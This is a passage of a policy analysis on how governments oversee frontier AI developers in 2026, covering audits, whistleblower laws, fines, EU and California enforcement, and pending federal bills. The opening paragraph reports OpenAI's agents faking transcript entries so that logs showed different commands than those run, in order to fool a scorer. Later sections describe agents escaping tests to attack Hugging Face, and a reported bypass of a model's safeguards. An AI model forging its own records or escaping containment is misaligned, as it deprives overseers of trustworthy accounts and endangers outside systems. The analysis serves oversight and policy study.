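OpenAI's agents went further and tried to alter the record. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such faked entries. Every example the investigators found was small and obvious, and they found no agent that had erased its past actions, though they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

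The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people, but their techniques would also work against an auditor who relied on the same transcripts. Evaluators therefore need records of what a model did in normal internal use, as well as the results of staged tests. The company should store those records where its models can't reach them.

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article in the trade publication *Accounting Today*, that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The investigation at OpenAI supports the point about records, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions and the investigators had to reconstruct them. If the law specified which logs developers must keep, the next investigators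 could have a timeline from the start.

### Auditors, government testers and resident evaluators

Private auditors can pay enough to attract specialists, and several firms can try different methods. They are well suited to compliance audits, which resemble ordinary auditing and require fewer disputed judgements. But a company can also hire an auditor to defend itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike "to validate key findings". The work may have been careful, but OpenAI was the client and published the results.

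Government testers don't depend on fees from the developers they test, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should have. But they compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and their priorities can change with an election. A tester who receives only a finished model learns little about how the company uses it internally. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act's approach partly for this reason. In a comment that Trahan's office published, he called federally required third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly and to get "actual insight" into companies and their internal deployments.

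Evaluators who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the agents' messages, and the investigators first thought it meant a stage in a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A team that had left after two days would have published the mistake. But evaluators with a permanent place inside a company may come to see its problems as its staff do, and hesitate to embarrass people they work beside every day. Rotating them and having the government pay them would help.

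For the largest developers, resident evaluators whom the government assigns and pays look like the best choice for judging adequacy, with government specialists testing for weapons risks. Private firms could do the yearly compliance audits. This arrangement would cost more than any existing system, but only a few companies would need it.

### What employees know

Auditors may miss things they don't know to look for, such as a test that a manager cancelled or a warning that nobody wrote down. An employee may know about them. Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal give officials a source of information that the company does not control.

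California's whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have no protection. Illinois adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act also creates confidential channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

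Congress has moved backwards on whistleblower protections. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included both whistleblower protections and independent verification. The Canary Institute's commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the whistleblower protections the draft's best-thought-out provision, because they covered the whole industry, had no expiry date, and gave employees rights they could not sign away. The sponsors left these protections out of the FRONTIER Act in July.

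Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill has a public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but hiding records from a verifier is not such an incident. The channel therefore doesn't clearly cover this kind of wrongdoing, even though it would defeat the system of checks.

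An employee's report would still need checking, since one person sees only part of a large company and may misunderstand what they see. A verifier with access to unredacted records could often confirm or refute the report in days.

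## What can a government do when it finds a problem?

A regulator that discovers a broken promise or a dangerous model might fine the developer, demand more information, order the developer to change how it works, or stop the model from being used. The American state laws on frontier AI provide for fines and little else. The European Commission can also demand information and restrict a model's access to the European market. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not yet passed, would let a federal official suspend a model, even one the developer uses only internally.

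### Fines

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York and Illinois allow the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Union allows far larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with annual revenue above €500 million.

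A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. At that rate, its revenue would cover California's maximum fine in under 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | For a developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% of annual revenue |
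| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 0.006% of annual revenue per violation |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $1.5 billion |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | $900 million over a 90-day order |

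Suppose this developer could make an extra $50 million by skipping a test that its safety framework promises and releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if the company were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000 in California and up to $150 million in Europe, though regulators seldom impose the maximum. The state fines are too small to deter a company of this size by themselves, so deterrence depends mostly on bad publicity and the threat of other lawsuits. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that penalties should rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

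New York's RAISE Act bans all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk but, according to the law firm Davis Polk, provides no way to enforce that ban. The state can punish only large developers, and only for certain violations, such as breaking their frameworks, failing to report an incident, or lying about whether they follow their frameworks. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

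### New York's new office

From January 1, 2027, New York will have an office created specifically to oversee frontier developers, which California lacks. The office, which did not yet have a name when Davis Polk described it, will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. It will receive developers' disclosure statements, review their incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use, and report every year to the governor and legislature. Large developers will share the cost of running it.

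The department can accept a report made under federal rules instead of the incident report it requires, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. No such federal standard exists yet.

The department itself has little power to punish developers. If a large developer fails to file a disclosure statement or pay its share of the costs, the department can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus whatever it owes. A company that refused for a whole year would pay $365,000 in fines. For more serious violations, the department can pass its information to the state attorney general, who can seek the larger fines in court.

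The office's value therefore lies mostly in its staff. Staff who read every filing from a few developers should notice when a risk summary suddenly gets shorter or when two companies describe the same problem differently. But the office cannot order a developer to fix the problems they find.

### Demanding answers

The European Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it required leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests followed break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer.

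In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission's AI Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers asked. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

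The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

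#### The dispute over research

Any European case will have to address an exemption for research. The recitals of the EU AI Act exclude "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" until a company puts the model into service or on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that treating an escape as putting an agent into service would be "a bit of a stretch". The quotations appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

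An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

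For a model that has never left the company, Scannell's interpretation fits the text better. The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on whom the model harms, and the European Commission itself tells the public that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation". The Commission has a stronger case over the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI released that model to the public. Its case would also be stronger if a company were already using an unreleased model in its own business, since that is hard to describe as testing.

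Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). They would not be adequate if the companies' lawyers won the argument, because the EU would then have no authority over a developer while it tests a model with the safeguards switched off. Developers often run such tests to see what a model can do, as OpenAI did in July.

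#### California's subpoenas

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

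California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Whoever is right, a demand for information can lead to months of argument about what the company has to hand over.

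### Ordering a company to change

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court under two general laws that long predate frontier AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

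The older laws let Bonta ask for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53's fines can't do. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return any money it obtained improperly. State emergency officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, but the suit doesn't depend on whether it did.

The order to change is probably the most important part of the suit, because the fines are small unless the court counts violations generously. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000. It would be $5 billion if the court counted one violation against each entity for each of a million users who had relied on a misleading statement.

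OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the problem is common to the industry, a suit against one developer is a poor way to fix it, because a court order telling OpenAI how to isolate its tests would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta.

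Courts are also slow. The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, while developers release new models every few months.

### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The suspension or restriction could apply to the model's development, release, or use inside the company. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two stages.

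1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. The order expires after 45 days.
2. The Secretary can issue a final order only with a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.

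Each order must include its basis and the steps the developer has to take to get it lifted. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has taken those steps or the risk has passed. A developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that violates an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violation would be a crime.

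A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model out of use for 135 days. That is long enough for a serious investigation, since the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI.

But the power would not have stopped that attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, less than the 72 hours the bill gives developers to report an incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. If officials had heard about the first attack in time, an order could have kept the agents from running again and perhaps prevented their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

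The Secretary would also have had to show that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, even though the attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital network or a bank. OpenAI could have replied that the model had not tried to do so, and that the company had already shut it down. There is no agreed way to estimate such risks, so the outcome would have depended heavily on how far the judges deferred to the Secretary.

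The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. On other grounds, they could still use other powers, such as the export controls they applied to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Is disclosure enough?

Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but later decided that they were not enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell exactly how, or how best to test for it. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would produce the evidence for writing better rules later.

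Amodei thinks this evidence now exists. The essay's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability created risks for banks, infrastructure and national security. Amodei now wants AI regulated much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

Anthropic's accompanying framework gives policymakers a version of this power with narrow limits. A government agency could act only if:

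- the developer had not completed and published its required reports or evaluations
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Policymakers could also require the agency to go to court for each remedy.

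OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker power. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

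The two plans differ most in what happens when an evaluation takes too long. Under OpenAI's plan, the model would be released without one, whereas Anthropic's would make the missing evaluation itself a reason to stop the developer from deploying more models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes from its clause-by-clause analysis of OpenAI's plan that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the risks CAISI would evaluate, including loss of control.

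The OpenAI and Anthropic plans both came out before the Hugging Face attack, and neither fully addresses it. OpenAI's plan would require reports only of incidents "involving deployed models", which leaves out the internal model behind most of the attack. It would add periodic outside assessments of powerful internal models, but again no power to stop those models. Anthropic's plan would require risk reports that cover internal models, but none of its proposed remedies would halt a training run.

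Amodei went further in November 2026, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block risky training and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer normally took 180 days to get from one such model to the next, and no other work could continue during the wait, the cycle would lengthen by a third to a half. Outside evaluators could use that time to examine the new model before it helped build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

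### The case against a power to block

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator or gets rules written in its own favour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

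If a full outside evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 4 per cent for a rival with $500 million. A government testing body would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would test. OpenAI suggests temporary "tours of duty" in government for AI researchers, who might then judge a past or future employer. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the firms it was measuring.

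Supporters can reply that the thresholds exempt start-ups, and that a power to block releases would affect Anthropic and OpenAI first, which have the most to lose from a delay. Anthropic also suggests that the government should rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, who could pay into a common fund. If contributions rose with revenue, the smaller rival in the example would pay $200,000 for each $20 million that the larger company paid. The objection is therefore a good reason to change who pays for the checks and who chooses the evaluators, but a much weaker reason to leave the government without the power to act on the evaluators' findings.

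Others worry that officials will act too slowly. Amodei partly shares this concern and acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems, which Amodei wants to speed up. A comparable delay would make no sense for AI models, since developers would replace a model several times before anyone approved it. Time limits help, but each has to favour either the developer or the regulator if officials miss it. OpenAI's deadline and the 45-day limit in the FRONTIER Act both protect the developer from a slow agency. Under the Act, the model can return to use if officials haven't made their case in time.

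Political misuse is harder to guard against. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee and might suspend a model because its maker had angered the president, or spare one because its maker had donated to a campaign the president supported. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would let developers appeal quickly to a court. The federal bill provides for court review and for reports to Congress. Denying the government the power to suspend models would not remove the danger. The government needed no AI safety law to issue the June export directive against Anthropic's models, which came two days after the company published its framework.

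These protections mostly guard against an official who acts too readily, and do little about one who refuses to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consider an order when a verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to issue one. A developer could challenge an order in court, but the summary of the bill mentions no way to challenge a decision not to issue one.

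## What can the United States adopt now, and at which level of government?

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for frontier developers, but Congress has not. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and even a lesser agreement with a foreign power needs the consent of Congress. State officials also rarely see classified intelligence about what a model can do. Only the federal government can answer for the country when another government asks whether American developers are keeping a promise.

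*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect how the rest of the country and the world govern AI. Federal decisions may depend on state records, but federal officials may not see all of them, because SB 53 doesn't clearly authorize California to share its summaries of internal risk with them.

### What the president can do without Congress

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government without new legislation by relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess what industry can contribute to national defence. Applying the act to AI models was open to challenge, since Congress wrote it with factories and raw materials in mind. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, so the reporting duties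 lasted less than 15 months. A later president could revive them if Congress has kept the relevant parts of the act in force.

The government's main AI testing body has survived the change of president, though under new names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed similar agreements. Companies will supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

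These agreements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Although the centre is the office best placed to explain American test results abroad, its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

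#### The unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

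Because the order's threshold depends on ability, it could cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the state laws would miss. But only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The 30-day period also ends at a planned release, so the order would have set no date for the government to see the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

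Developers agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting on August 4, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public would not learn which models it covers or what the thresholds are, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Classifying the tests makes sense because they could show an attacker what to look for, but the case for hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the list of participating companies is weaker.

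*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, while the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or preclearance. Both descriptions can be right, because a company may legally refuse the review but has to consider what else the government could do to it, as Anthropic had learned in June.

#### Export controls as an emergency brake

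The June 12 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, and can send one without first writing a general regulation. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), someone had reported a way around the two models' safeguards that could have exposed their full hacking abilities. The letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide.

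On June 26, the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and no legislature or court could have acted that quickly.

But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They govern who may receive a technology, so a developer with an all-American staff could have kept using a restricted model internally, and the summer's worst incidents began with internal use. The letter also came from a government already in dispute with Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts that War Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to loosen safeguards on military use of its models.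 Nothing shows that the dispute led to the letter, but when a government acts quickly and explains little, outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons were safety or politics.

#### The September accord

Since September, the White House has also sought promises about how companies manage themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord that month and later agreed to deadlines with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent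 board committee meet to review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, is not among the six signatories.

The accord may have more legal force than it appears to. California is already suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises to the White House could face a similar suit in state court. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

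### What Congress has before it

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It covered topics from school lessons on AI to financial crime. In July they returned to its rules for frontier developers in the FRONTIER Act. That bill would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which could fix some of the vagueness that the state laws allow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

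In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, though the two were still talking. Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three.

| Proposal | Main duty | Who would oversee it | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Publish frameworks, report incidents, undergo outside checks | CAISI and licensed verifiers | Displaces laws on AI model development for three years | Discussion draft from June |
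| FRONTIER Act, July version | Similar, with more duties for larger developers | Commerce Department official and licensed verifiers | Replaces differing state rules with national ones | Introduced July 23, referred to committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | New Commerce Department regulator and independent verifiers | Keeps stronger state laws | Revised by Trahan |
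| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards, admit government evaluators | New Commerce Department regulator | Keeps stronger state laws | Outline November 19, then a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing a model | New Commerce Department regulator and independent verifiers | Keeps stronger state laws | Announced in the Senate December 3 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Disputed | Overrides state AI laws | No text published as of mid-September |
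| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA full access before release | NSA | None reported | Introduced September 18 |

The bills differ most over who tests the models. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make the NSA's review compulsory and extend it beyond hacking to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have to keep most of its findings secret, so neither the public nor another government could judge how strict the review had been.

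The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare. The bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would also let the government require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think the government could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

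The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because a developer would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. A statute would at least give developers a published procedure.

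Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a separate bill with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

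A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors without human help. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July call by AI company employees for an international effort to pace automated AI development.

### Should federal law displace state law?

Under preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a federal standard as a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or as a floor, which lets them require more.

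Supporters of a ceiling want to spare developers a patchwork of conflicting rules. Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act would give them "clear rules of the road", as Ripon Advance reported in July. The patchwork is still small, because only three states have passed frontier laws and those laws overlap heavily, but it would grow if more states added their own audits and deadlines. Legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills by March 2026, according to Mills, but that count includes every kind of AI bill, so it is weak evidence of a patchwork for frontier developers.

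An international agreement would strengthen the case for federal rules that override state ones. If U.S. states defined an incident or counted training compute differently, the federal government would have no single set of figures to give its partners. But Congress could solve this by setting common definitions and units, while still letting states require more audits or impose higher fines.

Opponents object that Congress would remove the country's only binding rules before its own had been shown to work. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The June 2026 draft was narrower and would have displaced only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year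 preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The Future of Privacy Forum expected even the narrow version to have its greatest effect on the frontier laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act). Laws on how companies use or sell AI would mostly have stayed in force, but they are hard to separate from laws on how companies develop it. For example, a state could still have regulated how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but perhaps could not have required the company to change how it trains the chatbot.

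The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework. If preemption took effect immediately, developers could spend that year with no legal duty to have one. A federal floor would avoid this problem because state laws would stay in force while the federal government writes its rules. It would also reduce the effect of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

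By December 2026, the federal debate had moved towards a floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). For frontier rules, a floor with common definitions is the better choice because it would give the country one set of figures while keeping the laws it already has.

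#### The president against the states

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so President Trump has tried to pressure states through the courts and federal funding. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, he created a task force to sue over state AI laws that his administration considers onerous, and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules conflict with the order's aims. The order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. Oliver Sylvain predicted in Tech Policy Press that it would be "DOA in Court".

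The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June. In May, Colorado had replaced its broader AI act with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare in court, because the Colorado law regulated decisions about individuals, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose catastrophic risks.

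California went further on September 18, 2026, when Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to advance independent oversight of AI and explore a kill switch. SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier, also included a kill switch.

### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

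Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. They had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 in WilmerHale's November count, with a few still undecided. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them decide which bills move in the Senate, and Democrats will choose the committee chairs and be able to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to ask how companies test their models, and how changes of leadership and staff have affected CAISSI's capacity and independence. Hearings could reveal some of what the White House has kept private, even if Congress passes nothing.

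Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so on WilmerHale's count Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing, so a bill like the MONITOR Act would probably need either enough Republicans to override a veto or for the White House to change its position. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, though presidents make many international agreements without submitting them as treaties.

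### What needs a new law

Federal and state officials could do the following under existing law:

- Publish the framework under Executive Order 14409, apart from the classified tests.
- Extend CAISSI's testing agreements to all frontier developers and to models used only internally, if the companies agree.
- Require reports on large training runs under the Defense Production Act, at the risk of a court challenge or repeal by the next president.
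- Restrict foreign access to a dangerous model through export controls.
- Specify in New York's regulations how much detail a safety framework needs.
- Sue developers under state consumer law for misleading claims about safety.

State legislatures would have to act to:

- Require yearly audits in California and New York.
- Broaden the definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53.

Only Congress could:

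- Create a lasting national duty to publish frameworks and report incidents, backed by fines.
- Give outside auditors or government evaluators a legal right to enter any frontier developer.
- Set safety standards that models must meet before release or internal use.
- Let officials suspend a model on safety grounds even if no foreigner has access to it.
- Give the federal testing centre a permanent legal basis and its own budget, for which the June draft proposed $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.
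- Displace state laws, or set common definitions for them.

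## Do other countries' rules match, and what do governments already share?

American and European rules agree fairly well on what a frontier developer should do, but much less on which models, harms and companies to cover. CSIS compared nine frameworks in mid-2026 and found four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing whether models have dangerous abilities, and taking steps to reduce the risks. All but one, a transparency proposal from Anthropic, also include security measures such as protecting model weights.

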